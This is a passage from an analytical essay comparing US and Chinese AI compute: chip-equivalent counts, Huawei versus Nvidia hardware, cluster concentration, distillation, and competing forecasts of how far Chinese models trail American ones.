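Agreeing on the scope would not remove the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's 90 percent interval runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, also a 2.7-fold difference. Converting that difference into months adds more uncertainty, because the result depends on the growth rate. If the relevant rate is 2.6-fold a year, the recent pace for the world's chip stock, the difference equals about a year of growth.

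### From peak operations to useful work

The H100e counts peak arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory, its links to other chips and its software. Tech Buzz China estimates how far Nvidia's GB300 is ahead of Huawei's Ascend 950DT:

| Measure | Advantage of the GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | About 2-fold |
| Peak arithmetic in equivalent formats | About 5-fold |
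| Output when serving users | 2.9- to 3.3-fold |
| Output when training a frontier model | 8- to 10-fold |

The last two rows come from an engineering model rather than side-by-side tests, but the direction makes sense. Generating an answer depends heavily on memory, where Huawei is fairly strong. Training takes more arithmetic and requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the others. In a well-tuned run on about 6,000 chips, Huawei reported using 30 percent of the chips' theoretical peak performance. Tech Buzz China assumes that a cluster of 50,000 would also lose 25 to 60 percent of its time to failures, restarts and delays, which would reduce the usable share to 12 to 23 percent of peak.

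A fixed conversion factor would also go out of date quickly. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) found that the links in Huawei's system had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 950 has closed that gap, with 2 terabytes a second against 1.8 for Nvidia's B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, though its memory is still only half as fast as the B300's.

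Software has been slower to catch up. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Chip counts don't measure such delays.

### From a national stock to one project

CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one developer to match its American rivals. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, more than all Chinese companies combined owned by Epoch AI's count.

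China's chips are spread among dozens of developers. In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Depending on the chip model, that is some 8,000 to 12,000 H100 equivalents, or at most around 1 percent of the national stock. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so its total is larger. Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but that model is well below the frontier.

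Chips from different Chinese manufacturers are hard to combine in one training run because they use different software, interconnects and number formats. The non-Huawei chips can still run separate experiments or serve users, which would free the Huawei clusters for training.

However, a follower can train a model with a fairly small share of its country's chips. Tech Buzz China estimates that pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming it was trained on as much text as Meituan's model. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days.

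The final training run may take a fifth or less of a project's compute, so the whole project would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's chips for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. That is enough for three to six such projects if nobody uses the chips for anything else.

CSIS expected China to be able to match clusters of 100,000 chips, and perhaps several times that, but to struggle once a single model needs millions. By chip count, China has reached 100,000. Huawei's Horinger site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* (in Spanish). But their combined computing power equals only 81,000 H100s, a small fraction of the largest American site's. A sister site at Wuhu should reach the equivalent of 151,000 H100s in December 2027, about a tenth of what the largest American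 site already has.

### From total compute to training and experiments

Even an exact count of a developer's chips would not show how many it uses to improve its models. ChinaTalk assigns 128,000 H100e to training, less than 5 percent of its estimate of the national stock. The training figure is a rough guess, scaled up from the one training run that DeepSeek disclosed in detail.

A country's training compute depends as much on the share of its chips used for training as on how many it has. A country with 1 million H100e that uses 20 percent of them for training has the same training compute as one with 2.7 million that uses 7.4 percent. In theory, followers should be able to put a larger share of their compute into final training runs, because they can skip experiments that others have already done. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and its only point of comparison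 was OpenAI.

Developers in both countries must divide their computing power between training models and serving users. Chinese developers can free some of it for training by publishing their models' weights, since customers can then run the models on their own chips. A country with a low compute total may therefore have more available for training than one would expect.

### Why the lag is months when the chip gap is many-fold

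A steady lag is easy to explain, because if compute grows at the same rate in both countries, the ratio between them and the lag in months both stay constant. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tentatively guesses that this happened, since China's overall disadvantage in compute does not seem to have changed much. It is harder to explain why the lag is only about seven months.

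The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that this would imply a 13-month lead, but the actual lead is about 6.5 months. The institute credits distillation with closing about half the gap.

The ratio of 16 makes sense only for training compute, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives it as the ratio of the two countries' total AI computing power. The same institute estimates that China currently has access to 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (in Russian). Sixteen times that is 74 million, while the whole world will have only about 52 million at the end of 2026 if its stock has kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

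A simple formula shows how the expected lag depends on the ratio and on software progress. If both countries have equally good software at any given time, then

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

With training compute growing fivefold a year, this gives:

| Yearly software gain | Growth in effective compute | Lag at a 5-fold ratio | Lag at a 16-fold ratio |
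|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 12 months | 21 months |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 5 months | 8.5 months |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the ratio of US to Chinese chip stocks at 5. If software improves threefold a year, that ratio explains the whole seven-month lag without any copying. A ratio of 16 would leave five months unexplained.

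Fast software progress is therefore one possible explanation. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, a 16-fold shortage of training compute puts China only 8.5 months behind. The formula probably understates the lag, however, because improvements that depend on scale help American developers more.

Copying also makes the race hard to forecast from compute figures. Ho finds that most methods don't help a follower more than a leader. Companies with more compute can test more ideas and pay more for talent, and leaders and followers can adopt each other's discoveries. Distillation is the main exception, though the evidence on how much compute it saves is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on one science test and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Ho guesses, with low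 confidence, that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute across a broad range of tasks, but not a tenfold one.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a twofold saving in compute equals three months of growth and a sixfold saving equals eight months. The institute's estimate of about six months for distillation is therefore plausible, but much smaller estimates are too.

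A follower can also lag because it has to wait for exclusive contracts to end. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes a cycle in which these contracts expire, Chinese developers buy what American ones have been using, and a new round of post-training begins. On this account, the lag depends on contracts and training schedules and would change little if China had more chips. The evidence is anecdotal, but the account is consistent with the trade in RL environments.

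Export controls may also take years to have their full effect. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that they limit a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. China was still drawing on reserves of H800s, foreign memory and about 3 million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei. If those reserves kept China's lag behind the United States short, its past lag is a poor guide to its future lag.

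Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and says that China's lag behind the United States could grow to nine months. But American companies have also strengthened their defenses against distillation, so forecasters could not tell from a longer lag alone whether reduced chip access or these defenses had caused it.

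Finally, benchmarks may understate Chinese models' lag, which would leave less to explain. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said the gap may even be widening because American companies have many unreleased models (eWeek, *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the two sides' models as at parity, but its index is built on market shares, so it is weak evidence about capability.

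These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. If copying keeps the lag short, the lag should grow when American companies restrict access to their models, but restricting access will change little if the cause is fast software progress. A forecaster who knew both countries' chip stocks exactly would still have to weigh these explanations.

### The forecast of a lasting American lead

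AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China will trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent, and it predicts little change through 2027.

The case is strong because its assumptions favor China. In the forecast, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and puts two thirds of them, or 10 percent of the world's compute, into a single national project. American chips remain divided among companies, and some chips still get past export controls. Even so, the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute. More researchers would not make up the difference, because experiments need chips. In the group's model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold.

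Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts in spring 2026, put the lag at around eight months and thought it might be growing. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can use their companies' best models before anyone else. Ho likewise warns that AI-assisted research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

The AI Futures Project forecast that China would trail the United States by three to six months, which was roughly right, since most measurements in 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. But the forecast assumed that China would have about 15 percent of the world's compute and concentrate it in a single national project. China's share appears to be nearer 10 percent, according to Epoch AI. There is also little sign of a single national project when Meituan, a delivery company, can train on three times as many domestic chips as DeepSeek's Huawei allocation. With fewer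 chips and less concentration than the forecast assumed, China should have been further behind than predicted. The forecast's rough accuracy is therefore weak support for forecasting the lag from compute.

Newman's suggestion that China was falling further behind looked wrong in July, when Kimi K3 came within about five months of the American frontier. By late November it looked more plausible. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and these account for part of the change. The American lead has probably grown since the summer, though one autumn of releases is too little evidence to establish a trend.

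### The forecast of equal models and unequal deployment

In an April 2025 article, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that this would matter less than people feared. He compared chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or sell them everywhere. If AI systems come to work like employees, the country with more chips can employ more of them. Heim put the American advantage at roughly tenfold, although the shares in the article's chart, 77 and 12 percent, give a ratio of 6.4.

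Heim's prediction about models was wrong, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Chinese models stayed at least four months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models did come close in user votes on Arena, where DeepSeek's R1 trailed the best American model by only 5 points in February 2025, but that was before Heim made the prediction.

The evidence gives more support to the argument about deployment. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in 2026 that the company could not make enough chips to meet demand in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

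Open weights make the race harder to forecast from compute, because a country's models can spread without its chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. TechRadar's *They can build a hospital in a weekend* cites a study that attributed almost a third of global AI usage to Chinese open models. Such shares can mislead if they leave out much of the market. For example, Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but most people who use Claude don't go through it. Because others can run open models on their own hardware, China's domestic compute limits how much AI service Chinese companies can sell from their own data centers more than it limits how widely people use Chinese models.

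Heim has since told TIME that the United States is ahead on most metrics, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

### The forecast of a Chinese advantage in the 2030s

Even *Why America Wins* concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI come only in the 2030s. A commenter on the discussion page *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a very serious chance that China will overtake the United States in both compute and capability after 2030. By then, China might have its own EUV machines, and American developers might be short of power.

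Power is the strongest part of this case. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, 49 gigawatts could run about 45 million H100e, at least 2.5 times what Huawei could make in 2030 on Epoch AI's most optimistic projection. A US power shortage could therefore narrow the gap more than Chinese chip factories could, though American companies could put some of the chips in countries with spare power.

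China's cheap electricity would help it more with serving users than with training models. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation per watt as Huawei's, so a site using Huawei's chips would have about 40 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia site with the same power supply. But Tech Buzz China estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300.

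So far, the supply of chips has limited China much more than the supply of power. Heffernan, who believes energy will decide the race, estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. Blablová and Rahman predicted that China would stay at least a generation behind in hardware for the next few years, and so far it has.

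Huawei is improving its designs quickly. It now plans to release its Ascend 960DT in early 2027, three quarters earlier than before, and the chip's memory should be slightly faster than that of Nvidia's B300. Manufacturing is a greater obstacle than design. The think tank CNAS estimates that only 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

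China could gain an advantage in the 2030s even if the United States leads until then. China would have to solve its manufacturing problems, and the United States would have to fail to solve its power problems. Events up to 2026 are weak evidence about whether either will happen.

### Shortages, policy and theft

A forecast based on national compute totals would miss much of the effect of a chip shortage. When American developers reserve more chips for paying customers, their next models may come later even though the American total hasn't changed. Chinese developers that rent chips abroad also have to compete with those customers as prices rise.

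Policy can change China's total computing power faster than its factories can. If the new American rule on rented chips cut off everything that ChinaTalk counted as rented, China's total would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100e. That loss equals two months of growth in effective compute at 15-fold a year, or more than three months of growth in training compute alone. The cutoff would also invalidate much of the Institute for Progress' forecast for 2027, in which rented chips make up 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100e. Export policy could have had the opposite effect. McGuire calculated in 2025 that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, but very few arrived. Either losing the rented chips or receiving those H200s would change China's total by more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

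American policy on the pace of AI development matters too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. If American developers held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from studying released models, which is unknown. Halving American compute would shorten the lead by only about three months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

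Anthropic forecasts that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing gaps in the export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from these measures. ChinaTalk's estimate supports the lower end of that range, but a 24-month lead would require China to lose much more than its ability to distill models.

Theft could suddenly invalidate any of these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes China stealing finished American models. Stealing a frontier model would eliminate China's lag in capability without increasing its stock of chips. China would still need chips to run the model at scale, and more chips to train a successor before the Americans moved ahead again.
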